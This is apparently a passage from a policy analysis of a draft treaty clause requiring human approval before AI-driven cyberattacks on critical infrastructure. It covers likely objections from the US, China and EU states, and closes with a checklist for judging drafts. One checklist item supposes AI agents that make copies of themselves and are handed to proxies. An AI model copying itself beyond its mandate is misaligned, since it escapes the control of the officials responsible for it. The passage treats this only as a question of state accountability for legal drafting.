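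The United States and China would find it awkward to oppose Clause C in principle, since both have endorsed human control of AI, but they would probably resist its details. American prosecutors have charged Russian officers by name over the Ukrainian blackouts, so any government would worry that a record of who approved an attack could be used to prosecute them. Governments could keep the name secret unless an inquiry asks for it.

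States that rely on automated defences would object to the words "in advance". *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* argues that a few seconds can make the difference between containing an intrusion and suffering devastating damage, and no official can study a foreign server that quickly. The drafter could let defence systems block traffic and isolate the defender's own machines without approval, and require approval only when they disrupt someone else's machines.

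Some EU governments might object to Clause C for the opposite reason, because it seems to allow any power-grid attack that an official has approved. The clause needs a sentence stating that approval does not make an unlawful attack lawful.

### A checklist for judging a draft

1. Does the draft forbid anything that is lawful now? Look for "contrary to international law" or similar words, and for a general statement elsewhere that the text leaves lawful operations alone.
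2. Could an attacker find out before launch whether a given system is protected? If the answer depends on a list that the victim can change in secret, the line is too uncertain for an absolute ban.
3. Does a breach depend on what officials intended? Check the rules that the draft refers to as well as its own wording.
4. Does it cover a service that stops without physical damage? Try it on a hospital whose records are locked but intact.
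5. Does it cover failed attempts and hidden access? If it bans access, ask whether the governments concerned would really stop spying on those systems.
6. Does it state that it applies in both peace and war, and what happens when an army uses the protected system?
7. How far does protection extend to the electricity, cloud services and telephone lines that a protected system needs? "Directly" and "foreseeably" give very different answers.
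8. If a person can approve an attack, what exactly do they approve? An order to disable one pump is a much clearer decision than an order to disable a satellite network.
9. Does it cover automated defences, including simple scripts with no AI?
10. Is the state responsible for everything its agent does, including the acts of copies the agent makes and of agents it gives to proxies?
11. Which records must the attacking state keep, and who can demand to see them?
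12. Does it state that leaving a target off the list does not permit attacks on it?
13. What verdict does it give on an operation that each signatory has carried out itself? A government that will not answer has probably not accepted the rule.
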